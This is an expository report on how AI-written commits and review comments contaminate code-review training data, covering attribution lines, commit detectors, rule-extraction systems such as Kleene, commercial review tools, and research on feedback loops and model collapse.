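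In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* to shorten the kernel's AI attribution line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gives software companies free advertising and adds little useful information. That may well be true for kernel maintainers, but the name is useful to someone who wants to keep one model's output out of its successor's training data. Brauner also mentioned that at least one maintainer removes the lines before applying a patch. Those patches look like unassisted work in the kernel's final history, even though the contributors followed the rule.

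The kernel's line also applies to a whole patch. It doesn't show which part an agent wrote or whether a reviewer used AI to comment on the patch.

A more detailed record is technically possible. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for storing AI contributions alongside human ones, including the model and the related conversation. Version 0.1.0 was released in January as a request for comments. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an assessment by a technology consultancy, notes that the specification could fill a gap left by `git blame`, the standard command for finding who last changed a line, which doesn't distinguish a person from an AI. The specification leaves open how to store the traces. Its usefulness for training data will depend on how many tools adopt it and whether projects publish the traces with their code, and neither is settled.

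### Detecting commits without their signatures

An agent's work may be recognizable even when the marks are missing. Horikawa and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. The commits came from three periods: before language-model assistants, after their arrival, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were available. They identified the work of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) by their signatures. They then deleted the signatures, replaced the remaining tool names with a placeholder, and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from human commits of the same period. They tested every detector on repositories not used in its training.

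One measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Using the scores as a filter also requires a threshold above which the detector flags a commit as an agent's. Precision is the share of flagged commits that are by agents, and recall is the share of agent commits that the detector flags.

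The best detector in the full test compared the words in commit messages and code changes, and it reached an AUC of 0.859. But agents made only 5.9% of the commits, and at a threshold chosen in advance, recall was 0.497 and precision was 0.332, so about two out of three flagged commits were labeled human.

Most of the signal came from how much the agents write. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A detector that used only the commit message also reached 0.859, so adding the code had not improved the ranking. With only the code change, the figure fell to 0.716. A different detector with 32 features, including message format, file types and coding style, reached 0.792. A version of it that used only the counts of message words, changed lines and changed files reached 0.789.

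Horikawa and colleagues therefore paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository and month, in the same programming language, and with similar amounts of text and code. On these pairs, the 32-feature detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. The word-based detector scored 0.600. Copilot's commits remained easier to recognize, with AUCs of 0.692 for the 32-feature detector and 0.737 for the word-based one.

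A stronger model barely improved detection. Given 16 labeled examples, GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached an AUC of 0.802 on 4,000 of the commits, compared with 0.799 for the word-based detector on the same sample.

A detector is also easy to overrate when workflow clues are left in the data. Copilot often writes a line reading "Initial plan" in its commit messages, and 85% of its sampled messages had a co-author line, compared with 6% of human ones. When the researchers left such lines in, the word-based detector's AUC for Copilot on the size-matched pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.907, because the detector was mostly recognizing the workflow.

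The size-matched result is probably the most relevant to review data, because fix-up commits are often small, like the two-line check in the user-lookup function. The commit message may also be just "address review comment". If a developer copies an agent's code and writes that message by hand, the commit lacks the strongest clue that AI was involved.

### The same filter on 100,000 commits

Suppose a builder applies the best detector to 100,000 commits with the same share of agent work. Agents made 5,900 of them. At a recall of 0.497, the filter removes about 2,930 of these. At a precision of 0.332, those 2,930 are a third of everything it removes, so about 5,900 human commits go too. (That this equals the original number of agent commits is a coincidence.)

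| | Agent commits | Human commits | Share by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,900 | 94,100 | 5.9% |
| Removed | 2,930 | 5,900 | 33.2% |
| Kept | 2,970 | 88,200 | 3.3% |

The builder has lost about 6% of the human commits and cut contamination from 5.9% to 3.3%. For some purposes that is worth it, because human commits are plentiful. But the human commits most likely to be lost are those with long, careful messages, because they look most like an agent's, and these are the ones a builder would like to keep.

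The precision is low mainly because agents made a small share of the commits. If agents had made half of the 100,000 commits and the detector still flagged the same proportion of each group, about 89% of the flagged commits would be by agents, even though the detector would be no better. Similarly, in the study, the precision for Claude Code in later months rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as its share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. A published precision figure is therefore of little use unless the builder's data has a similar share of AI work.

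Raising the threshold didn't help much either. When Horikawa and colleagues flagged only the 1% of commits that the 32-feature detector scored highest, precision was 0.316 and recall was 0.053.

All of these figures treat unsigned commits as human, but some must contain AI work. This makes the filtered data look cleaner than it is, and it could make the detector look worse than it is, because some apparent false alarms may be correct. Suppose that agents really wrote 10% of the 94,100 commits labeled human. If the detector caught these as often as it catches signed AI commits, about 8.4% of the kept commits would be AI work. If it flagged them only as often as other commits labeled human, the share would be 12.9%. Both are well above 3.3%. The 10% is invented, and nobody has measured the real share.

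A commit whose signature a researcher has deleted also differs from one whose author never left a signature. A developer who switches off attribution may rewrite the message or tidy the code as well, and detectors trained on signed commits have no reliably labeled examples of this behavior.

### New agents and later months

A builder will also meet agents newer than the detector's training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of training. The word-based detector, previously the best, got an AUC of only 0.524 when Claude Code was left out. The 32-feature detector got 0.702, but with a threshold chosen for the familiar agents it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or roughly 700 of 141,034. Its AUCs were about 0.9 for Cursor, Devin and Jules when each was left out. However, those three had only about 1,500 commits in total, and a detector that has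 learned from Claude Code to look for long messages may simply do well on other wordy agents.

Performance also changed over time. A detector trained only on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a fall in the share of Copilot messages that contained "Initial plan", from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April. So a small change in Copilot's templates probably made its commits harder to detect for a few months. Anyone using the detector to track the spread of AI might have concluded that developers were giving up on Copilot.

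For Claude Code, the same detector's ranking held up fairly well, but its threshold did not. It flagged at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Retraining with data up to July 2026 helped, particularly for the word-based detector, whose August AUC rose from 0.631 to 0.801. But retraining requires fresh commits with reliable labels, and those labels again come from signatures.

Human commits have also changed. Between the period before language models and the period of coding agents, their messages became longer and their changes touched more lines per file. People may have picked up the agents' habits, or more of the commits counted as human may contain AI work. A detector can't distinguish between these explanations, and both make human and AI contributions harder to tell apart.

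### Review comments are harder still

There seems to be no published test of an AI-text detector on code review comments. The nearest evidence comes from *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight general text detectors on comments inside source code. Most such detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words.

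The researchers set thresholds using 225 original comments from files last modified before 2021 and 702 comments written by models. They left out comments shorter than ten tokens, about the length of "Please put an upper bound on the number of ids", because detectors do worse on short text. Binoculars, the detector with the best overall score, found 79% of the model-written comments but also flagged 32% of the human ones. Fast-DetectGPT found 69% and flagged 16%. These figures are favorable because the researchers measured them on the same data they used to choose the thresholds.

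If 10% of a project's review comments were AI-drafted and Fast-DetectGPT did equally well on them, it would correctly flag 69 of every 1,000 comments and wrongly flag 140. About one third of the flagged comments would be AI-drafted, the same precision as for commits.

When Ji and colleagues ran detectors on eight real projects, the share of code that their code detector attributed to AI fell overall between 2021 and 2025, even though developers widely adopted AI tools during those years. The detector is probably responding to something other than AI authorship, though these projects may have gone against the trend.

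People can sometimes spot an AI comment. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), four judges ranked a ChatGPT comment alongside the three best human comments on the same code. The researchers tried to control for style, but warn that ChatGPT's more polished grammar and wording sometimes made its comments recognizable. The judges could compare four comments side by side, though, while a dataset builder usually sees only one. The reviewer may also have shortened that comment, which leaves a detector less text to analyze.

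### Estimating a share without sorting the comments

A builder who can't tell whether an individual comment is AI-written may still be able to estimate how many are. Researchers have done this for conference peer reviews. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced the method because detectors of individual texts were unstable.

The first step is to collect reviews from before AI tools were common, and to have a model write reviews from the same instructions that the human reviewers received. The researchers measure how often each word occurs in the two collections. This gives a distribution P for human text and a distribution Q for AI text. They then treat the new reviews as a mixture, in which an unknown fraction α follows Q and the rest follows P, and choose the α that makes the observed texts most probable. In its simplest form, that means maximizing

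Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the i-th text and the sum covers the whole collection.

For example, suppose "robustness" appears in 2% of human comments, 10% of AI comments, and 4% of the comments in a new dataset. The share of AI comments in that dataset is then (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 25%. But the word is weak evidence about any one comment, since only 62.5% of the comments that contain it are by AI, and most AI comments don't contain it. With thousands of comments and many words, the errors largely cancel out, so even short comments can be used to estimate the share.

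The researchers checked the method on mixtures where they knew the true share. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the same procedure, using human reviews that the researchers had not used to estimate P. By contrast, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (2024) describes an attempt to detect individual AI-written peer reviews. Peer reviews are normally much longer than code review comments, which makes them easier to classify individually.

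The assumptions of the mixture method would fit code review less well. The human distribution has to come from old comments, and if people's style has changed since, as it has in commit messages, the method will attribute some of that change to AI. The AI distribution depends on the model and the instructions, and reviewers use many of both. Reviewers also post some kinds of draft more readily than others, as they did with refactoring at Mozilla and Ubisoft, so posted drafts differ from the raw output used to estimate the AI distribution. Researchers could reduce this last problem by using drafts that people had accepted, if a company released them.

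An accurate estimate of the share of comments written by AI could help a dataset builder choose between sources, for example if one project's comments from 2026 are 5% AI-written and another's are 40%. It wouldn't be enough to clean a dataset, because it doesn't identify which comments to remove.

### Wording and judgment

Suppose the reviewer who remembers the database outage writes a rough note in Portuguese and asks a model to put it into polite English. The posted comment reads, "Consider enforcing an upper bound on the number of ids to prevent excessive database load." A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag it, and the builder would discard a finding that came entirely from the reviewer's memory. The same detector would pass "maybe rename this?" as human if a reviewer typed it, even if the idea came from a model's draft.

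## When a model turns human comments into review rules

Human review comments can also guide a model without retraining it. One model reads old comments and writes general rules from them, and a second model receives those rules with its instructions when reviewing new code. People can read, edit or delete a rule, which they can't easily do with something a model learned in training. But the rule's wording comes from a model, even if a person wrote the entire original comment.

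Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, followed such rules from the original comments through 65 days of use. They studied Kleene, a review system they built at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Developers there run Kleene on their own changes before opening a pull request.

### From a review thread to a rule

The process starts with review threads from merged pull requests in 19 repositories. A language model carries out every later step except deployment.

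| Step | What happens | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The team gathers past review threads | 3,579 threads |
| Filtering | A model looks for points that are valuable, reusable and not duplicates | 2,230 threads left after one pass, 961 after another |
| Reproduction test | A model reviews the original change without seeing the human comment | 974 threads tested, 627 kept |
| Drafting | A model writes rules from the threads | 567 threads with a draft |
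| Rewriting | A model merges similar drafts and adjusts their wording | – |
| Deployment | The rules go into a folder for their repository | 544 rules |

More threads went through the reproduction test than passed the filters because early versions of the pipeline did not always enforce the order of the steps, and the early logs have gaps.

During rewriting, the reviewing model tries the draft rule on the original change and on an artificial example generated from the rule's text. A model makes the rule more specific if the reviewing model misses the problem in the original, and more general if it misses the problem in the artificial example. The loop keeps the most general wording that passes both checks. Neither check uses code that the reviewing model should not flag, so a rule that applies too widely can still pass.

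One real thread closely resembles the invented request for an upper bound on the number of ids. A reviewer suggested setting a maximum and minimum number of ids in an API schema, which defines the requests a service accepts. The rule kept that instruction and added a reason: without an upper bound, database queries, loops and calls to other services grow with the length of the list and can slow or overwhelm the system.

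Two months later, a developer on another branch added an error notification inside a loop over records. Kleene cited the ids rule and commented that the notification "creates exactly this per-element external call". The log records a code change in response.

The later comment may well be good advice, but it relies on a reason the model added. Asada and colleagues found nothing in the original thread that matched that reason. The reviewer may have had it in mind or may have been thinking of something else. In the invented example, a model with no information about the database outage could also supply a sensible general reason for the limit.

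### What the reproduction test selects

The reproduction test checks whether a model would have raised the reviewer's issue on its own. Kleene restores the repository to the commit on which the reviewer commented and hides the comment. A model then reviews the change in up to three attempts, without access to the project's history, and a model acting as judge compares the review comments with the human one. If the reviewing model doesn't raise the same issue in any attempt, the thread goes on to drafting. This happened with 627 of the 974 tested threads (64%).

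Comparing a human reviewer's comment directly with what a model can do is a clever way to find what the reviewer added. It also partly filters out contamination. If a reviewer had posted an AI draft, a similar model would often make the same point, and Kleene would drop the thread without anyone having to detect who wrote the comment. A draft from a different model, or from one with access to more of the project, could still get through.

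But a model can also fail to reproduce a comment because the comment is wrong or expresses one reviewer's taste. One Kleene rule came from a single sentence asking a colleague to write "opportunity" in full. The rule is useful if the team shares that convention, but it could be just the reviewer's preference. The filters are supposed to remove comments of little value, but they also depend on a model's judgment.

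A model can also miss a point by chance. If it raises a point in 30% of independent attempts, it will miss that point three times in a row with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Some of the 627 threads therefore probably contain points the model could have raised in another attempt. A newer model might raise many more of them, making the rules based on those threads unnecessary.

The judge can be too lenient or too strict. It might treat "validate the ids" as equivalent to "limit the number of ids" and discard the human point, or it might treat "cap the length of this list" as a different issue and keep a point the model had already made. Asada and colleagues can't recheck these decisions because the logs contain the judge's verdicts and reasons but not the comments it compared. In a separate part of the study, a model and one of the researchers scored the same 42 items and agreed on 31. The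 model was more lenient in 10 of the 11 disagreements. If the reproduction judge was lenient in the same way, Kleene lost some real human contributions.

### What the model added

Asada and colleagues examined 12 rules in detail, along with all 103 later comments that named them. They divided the rules into clauses and found 56 that at least one later comment cited as a reason.

| Relation to the original thread | Clauses |
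|---|---|
| A human comment states the clause | 2 |
| A human comment states part of it, and the rule adds conditions or steps | 38 |
| No corresponding passage could be located | 16 |

Of the 56 clauses, 2 came entirely from reviewers' comments and another 38 contain part of what a reviewer wrote. Still, all 12 rules have at least one clause that goes beyond its source, and 9 have at least one with no source passage. Some of the added material is instructions for the reviewing model, such as checking side effects before acting or treating some cases as outside the rule.

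These proportions may not hold for all 544 rules. To compare the comments Kleene presented with those it withheld, the researchers chose rules that had led to both. A model also divided and classified the clauses. One of the researchers checked the results rule by rule and found them supported for 11 of the 12 rules.

A later comment can name a rule without requesting a change. The researchers selected 24 of the 103 comments so that they would have both requests and non-requests. Of the other 79, 45 requested no change, and 27 of those 45 said that the rule applied. In one case, Kleene applied a rule against repeated code but requested nothing because the repetition was already noted in the code and in a linked issue. A count of how often Kleene names each rule would include this comment, although the developer had nothing to do.

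### Whether the additions helped

Asada and colleagues tested what the rewriting contributed by giving a reviewing model either the rule, the unedited thread or neither. They used five rules that contained exceptions and built 20 code changes from real files. Ten changes had a problem the model should report, and the other ten did not, because the rule's trigger was absent or its exception applied.

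| What the model received | Problems reported in full, out of 10 | Unwanted requests when the trigger was absent, out of 5 | Unwanted requests when the exception applied, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Unedited thread | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the improvement in finding problems came from the human comment itself. Given only the sentence about "opportunity", the model flagged other abbreviated names that did not appear in the thread, so it could generalize without a rewritten rule.

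The rule did better than the thread on two more problems, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 40 percentage points. On both problems, the model given the thread described the underlying problem but left out one required detail. The researchers could see the rules when they designed the cases and scoring criteria, which may have favored the rules.

The exceptions look like a stronger argument for rewriting, since the model with the thread made unwanted requests in four of five cases and the model with the rule in two, but this difference is also too small to be conclusive. For two of the exception cases, the researcher who checked the code could not confirm the exception or remedy from the code alone. The scores in those cases measure only whether the model followed the rule, so if the rewriting model had invented a bad exception, following it would still have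 counted as a success.

Rules may have practical advantages that the experiment did not measure. The researchers gave the model the right thread each time, but a working system would have to find it among thousands. Kleene's reviewing agent reads a short trigger for every rule in the repository and opens only the rules that seem relevant.

### How many rules developers ended up using

During the 65 days, 464 rules were in place for at least one review in their repository. The agent named 259 of them (56%) as the basis for a comment. For 195 rules (42%), at least one of those comments was not withheld, and for 94 (20%), a recorded code change followed at least one of them.

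The agent never named the other 205 rules, although the median rule could have come up in 27 reviews. The situations those 205 rules describe may not have recurred, or the agent may have failed to open the right rule. The logs don't show which explanation is correct because they don't record which rules the agent opened. If the agent had named rules at random within each repository, about 130 would still have gone unnamed, so many of the 205 may have gone unnamed for reasons unrelated to their quality.

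The agent also withheld about half of the comments that were based on rules, after checks such as whether the developer would find the grounds persuasive. This probably spared developers some unhelpful comments, but nobody checked whether the agent withheld the right ones.

A recorded code change may not reflect a developer's approval, because Kleene has an automatic mode that repairs code without a decision from the developer. For 17 of the 94 rules, code changes followed only in this mode.

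The rules still transferred some knowledge. Asada and colleagues identified 180 pairs, each linking an old thread to a later comment that led to a change. In 122 of them, the later review ran under an account that had neither helped write the original pull request nor taken part in the thread. A rule can bring a reviewer's request to colleagues who never saw it, even if the model has changed the reasoning.

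The team could not tell in advance which rules would be useful. Selecting the half that ranked highest on features such as length and the presence of examples would have kept 53.8% of the rules that later produced a presented comment. A random half would have kept 49.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Retiring rules that developers ignore

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu et al., 2025) describes a ByteDance code review system with 219 rules drawn from the company's automated code checkers and from human review comments. ByteDance also fine-tuned the system's models on past comments, after another model had expanded short human remarks into full descriptions with suggested fixes. The team uses later code changes to decide which rules to keep, and it can switch a rule off without retraining anything.

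Of the comments developers see, the team tracks the percentage whose flagged lines someone later changes. It calls this the "Outdated Rate". People also label a sample of comments each day as correct or incorrect. If a rule's comments are usually correct but rarely lead to changes, the team considers retiring the rule. One such comment objected to an unexplained number 100 in a program. The comment was consistent with the coding standard for the Go programming language, but the developer disliked it.

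For Go, the Outdated Rate rose from about 15% in the first ten weeks to 26.7% in week 18, after the team had begun removing weak rules. The rate for human comments at ByteDance varied between 35% and 46%. Part of the improvement comes from removing weak rules, which raises the average even if the remaining comments are no better. If two rules produce equally many comments, with rates of 30% and 10%, dropping the weaker rule raises the average from 20% to 30%. Developers still benefit because they see fewer comments they don't want.

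Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can include edits unrelated to the comment. It also reflects how easy a problem is to fix. Developers changed the code after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors but only 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands. The SQL injection figure is based on few comments, some of which may have been false alarms. Still, a team that retires accurate rules because developers ignore them could lose warnings about serious problems that are tedious to fix.

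Greptile's *Memory and Learning* describes a similar approach with a safeguard. The tool compares a pull request's first and last commits to see which comments developers addressed, and it suppresses types of comments that a team keeps ignoring. In the company's example, it stops commenting on missing semicolons after three such comments are ignored, but it never suppresses comments about logic errors and always flags security problems.

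### Tools that learn from replies and reactions

Many commercial tools turn feedback on their own comments into rules. According to Zhao, Cursor's Bugbot learns from downvotes, from replies explaining what was wrong with a finding, and from human comments on problems it missed. It tests candidate rules on new pull requests, activates those that gather enough support, and disables active rules that get consistently negative feedback. By April 2026, more than 110,000 repositories had turned this feature on, and Bugbot had generated over 44,000 rules for them, fewer than one per repository on average.

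Human comments on missed problems resemble the threads that pass Kleene's reproduction test. But a reviewer on a live pull request may have read Bugbot's comments first and been anchored by them.

A reply contains far more information than a downvote. In an example from CodeRabbit's *Learnings*, the tool recommends nested error handling, and a developer replies that the team prefers early returns with specific error codes because these are easier to debug and the team's monitoring tools can track them. CodeRabbit stores the preference in its own words, giving readability and easier error tracking as the reasons. This is a fair paraphrase, but it omits the monitoring tools.

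Developers seldom reply to AI review comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, found that developers had replied to 31,073 of 332,693 CodeRabbit comments, or 9%. When they replied, they rejected the suggestion 56.3% of the time and accepted it 36.4% of the time. They rejected maintainability suggestions more often for conflicting with their practices or intentions than for being invalid. Those reasons are useful for writing a rule. But developers may have left the other 91% of comments unanswered because they agreed, disagreed or never read them, and those who disagree may be more likely to reply.

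Other tools start mainly from human reviewers' comments, and their filters favor different kinds of knowledge. Qodo considers only comments that developers accepted and acted on, and it usually requires a pattern to recur. Requiring recurrence protects a team from one person's taste, but it could exclude a comment from the only reviewer who remembers a past outage. Qodo makes an exception for reviewers with strong ownership of the code, which may preserve some of this knowledge. Kodus learns only from comments of more than 100 characters and excludes those by bots. It would skip "Please put an upper bound on the number of ids" because it is too short, but a longer AI draft posted under a reviewer's name would pass both filters.

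Several of these tools activate new rules without human approval. Qodo does so by default for organizations that joined since September 2026, and Kodus does so unless a team turns on approval. CodeRabbit also applies new preferences from conversations immediately by default. If a team sets a waiting period, the preferences take effect when it ends unless an administrator rejects them. Automatic activation removes the human check on whether a rule is sound, and Yang, He and Zhou found AI reviewers poor at raising such doubts.

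### Where the loops close

A rule can influence later comments and code, and a tool may then treat the response as evidence for keeping the rule. This loop doesn't require retraining a model, unlike loops that run through model weights. The table shows where human judgment enters each system and how the loop could continue without it.

| System | What a rule starts from | What keeps or removes the rule | How the loop could close without new human judgment |
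|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene | A human comment the model did not reproduce | People can delete it, but rarely did | Kleene applies the rule and repairs the code in automatic mode |
| BitsAI-CR | Automated checks and human comments | Human accuracy labels and later code changes | Agents edit the flagged lines, which raises the Outdated Rate |
| Bugbot | Reactions, replies and human comments on missed problems | Later feedback on its findings | An agent fixes a finding, and Bugbot treats the fix as support for the rule |
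| CodeRabbit | Replies, or preferences inferred during a review | Administrators can edit or delete it | CodeRabbit infers a preference and applies it without any reply |
| Copilot memory | A pattern Copilot finds in code | Copilot checks the code and renews the memory | Copilot writes the code, learns from it and follows the result |

The possibility for Bugbot is partly a guess, because Cursor's documentation reports an acceptance rate for each rule but doesn't define acceptance or explain how fixes by Cursor's own agents affect it. Cursor does limit automatic fixes pushed to an existing branch to three attempts per pull request, so that the reviewer and the fixer don't trigger each other indefinitely.

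Copilot can create, check and renew a memory without any human comment. In GitHub's (2026) example, Copilot finds during a review that the same version number appears in three files. It stores a memory that the three must match, with references to the relevant lines. Before another Copilot agent uses the memory, it checks those lines. If they still support the memory and it seems useful, the agent stores it again with a new date.

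In GitHub's tests, agents consistently caught and corrected planted memories that contradicted the code. With memory turned on, positive feedback on Copilot's review comments rose from 75% to 77%. Checking memories against the code works well for facts about the code, but it can't show whether the team wants the code to be that way. If a coding agent had cut long lists of ids to 100 in three places, Copilot could store this as a convention, confirm that all three references match the code, and apply the convention in a fourth place.

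Recording the origin of each rule makes such loops easier to notice. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which engineers turn accepted review comments into instructions for coding agents. Each rule has a field for its source. Of the first 18 rules, 7 came from human reviewers, 4 from review bots, 4 from the system's own analysis and 3 from production errors. The researchers tracked nine mistakes and saw none recur after adding rules against them, but they had no comparison group and followed only 11 working sessions.

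Some products also preserve the evidence behind a rule. Qodo links each rule to its source pull requests, and Augment Code's *Code Review Memory* keeps a log of the original feedback beside the shorter guidance that its reviewing agents read. Augment Code also gives explicit human feedback more weight than reactions or inferred outcomes. The linked pull requests and logged feedback let a team compare a rule with what people wrote. A source label alone would correctly attribute Kleene's ids rule to a human reviewer, but a team would need the thread to see that the reviewer had asked for limits and written nothing about calls to other services.

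## What happens when models train on each other's reviews and fixes

The loops in Kleene, Bugbot and Copilot's memory run through stored text, which a team can read and delete. A slower loop runs through model weights. In the earlier example, a reviewer posts an AI-drafted comment asking for a clearer function name. Suppose a coding agent then makes the change, and a dataset builder later collects the pull request as human review. The next model trained on it becomes very slightly more likely to generate comments requesting better names, but no more likely to generate comments requesting an upper limit on the number of ids, because nobody requested one in that review. Reviewers then use that model to draft comments, and the process repeats.

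A single pull request has no noticeable effect, but over many pull requests and several generations of models, small preferences like this one could cancel out or build up.

### Whose habits the next model learns

A company's review tool may comment on thousands of public projects, and the company may then train its next model on those comments. The comments mostly repeat what the earlier model had learned, including its mistakes. The new information comes from what developers did with the comments, so there may be none where an agent reviewed its own code and nobody replied.

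A model can also learn from a competitor's output. Comments by another company's tool will catch some problems that the model's own predecessor would have missed, and will contain some errors it would not have made. This exchange can improve each model. But if every company trains on the same public projects, their models may share more mistakes, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence that they are right.

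The influence is hardest to trace when it passes through people. A reviewer who has read AI drafts every day for a year may start asking for input validation the way the drafts do, even with the tool switched off. Unlike anchoring, which affects one review, this habit affects every review they write. A perfect detector of AI text would correctly classify their comments as human-written, but when many reviewers share the habit, their comments vary less than they used to. The trend toward longer human commit messages may be an early sign of this.

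### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows when a preference builds up. All the numbers here are invented. Take some issue, such as missing tests, and let h be the share of pull requests in which people raise it and m the share in which the current model does. Let α be the share of the training data that comes from AI, and δ the skew that each round adds, for example because the tool favors comments that are easy to write. The next model's rate is then

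m(next) = (1 − α)h + αm + δ.

The rate settles when m(next) equals m, which gives

m = h + δ/(1 − α).

With no skew, the loop returns to the human rate as long as the AI share of the data is below 100%, though a larger share slows the return. If AI supplies half of the data, half of any gap between the model and people disappears each round. If AI supplies 90%, closing half of the gap takes about seven rounds.

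With skew, the rate at which the model settles depends heavily on the AI share, α. If people raise the issue in 10% of pull requests and each round adds one percentage point, the model settles at 12% when α is 0.5 and at 20% when α is 0.9. The one-point skew therefore grows to two points in the first case and ten in the second.

A negative skew is worse for rare issues. Suppose people raise a problem in 2% of pull requests and each round of training subtracts half a percentage point. If half of the data comes from AI, the model settles at raising the problem in 1% of pull requests. If three quarters does, the model eventually stops raising it. A comment that only one reviewer knows to make, such as a request for a particular limit, could disappear this way.

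All of this assumes that people's own rate stays the same. Suppose instead that in each round people move a tenth of the way from their own rate toward the current model's.

| AI share of the data | Model settles at, if people stay at 10% | After 20 rounds, if people move toward the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | People 13.1%, model 14.7% |
| 0.9 | 20% | People 17.5%, model 22.5% |

The rates in the last column are still rising. People follow the model and the model trains on their data, so the skew raises both rates by about 0.17 points per round in the upper row and 0.5 in the lower one. Even without skew, the rates no longer return to the original human rate. If people start at 10% and the model at 20%, they meet at 11.7% when α is 0.5 and at 15% when α is 0.9. A dataset builder who compared the model with people at that point would find perfect agreement.

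### Where the skew comes from

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar result for datasets that keep growing. In their setting, people and the latest model both add labeled examples each round, and the next model trains on everything so far. If training never adds more than δ to a bias in the data, the total bias stays below δ times the ratio of all new examples to new human ones. With 100 human and 900 model examples per round, the limit is ten times δ, as in the calculation above. Like that simpler calculation, the proof assumes that human behavior doesn't change.

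Their explanation of skew also applies to review tools. Suppose two thirds of a set of photographs of health workers are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, while one that picks labels in proportion to the data will keep the two-thirds share. In their experiments on generated text, toxicity and repetition grew much faster when the model searched for the most likely wording than when it sampled.

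A review tool that posts only its highest-ranked comments is closer to the program that always answers "nurse". If one reviewer in twenty would mention a problem, a tool that ranks comments by how common they are may never post that comment, which would add skew even if the training were perfectly faithful to the data.

Reviewers also skew the data when they choose among drafted comments. In the RevMate trial at Ubisoft, their choices shifted the mix of comments toward refactoring. A model trained on the accepted comments would suggest more refactoring, giving reviewers more of those comments to choose from. That may be what reviewers wanted from a tool, but it would misrepresent what they look for on their own.

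### The dispute over model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about such loops. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the original text and began to produce sequences that the first model would never have written. They declined only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

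Models trained on other models' output lose rare cases partly because of sampling. Suppose one comment in 10,000 concerns a particular kind of outage, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 10,000 comments. The chance that none of them mentions the outage is about 37%. If none does, the next model cannot recover the subject by training only on those comments. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

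Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that real datasets grow and usually keep the old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, either replacing the data each round or adding the new stories to the old. Replacing the data made the models worse, while adding to it kept error level or reduced it. The amount of data explained only part of the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

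They also proved this for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², so the total added error never exceeds about 1.64 times the amount added in the first round.

Average error can hide the loss that matters most in code review, however. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with generated faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the later models still stopped producing details such as glasses. A review model could similarly keep a good average score while it stopped asking about outages. (The children's stories are also an odd choice of "real" data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.)

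The argument has continued partly because researchers define collapse differently. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, whereas Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare cases. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) distinguishes between replacing training data, accumulating it and mixing synthetic data with real data, and cites work in which mixing avoids collapse if the synthetic part is small. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery "nearly impossible" once a model has collapsed, but describes several ways to prevent collapse.

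### What a filter can and cannot fix

Companies seldom train on raw model output without first discarding the bad parts. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how this filtering affects models that are repeatedly retrained on their own output. The verifier, which could be a person or a better model, only accepts or rejects each generated example. In one demonstration, an image model started from 500 handwritten digits and was retrained 40 times on its filtered output. Its final digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degenerated.

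The team's mathematical analysis of linear regression shows that filtering reduces random error at first, but over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's own estimate. The verifier's strictness changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. For review data, this means the people who accept drafts gradually determine which changes the model recommends. If they accept the drafts that sound familiar, later models will converge on familiar comments.

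*Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. When each round used the same amount of data, models trained on their own answers, filtered by a scoring model, improved for several rounds and then declined. They mostly kept improving when the amount grew from round to round.

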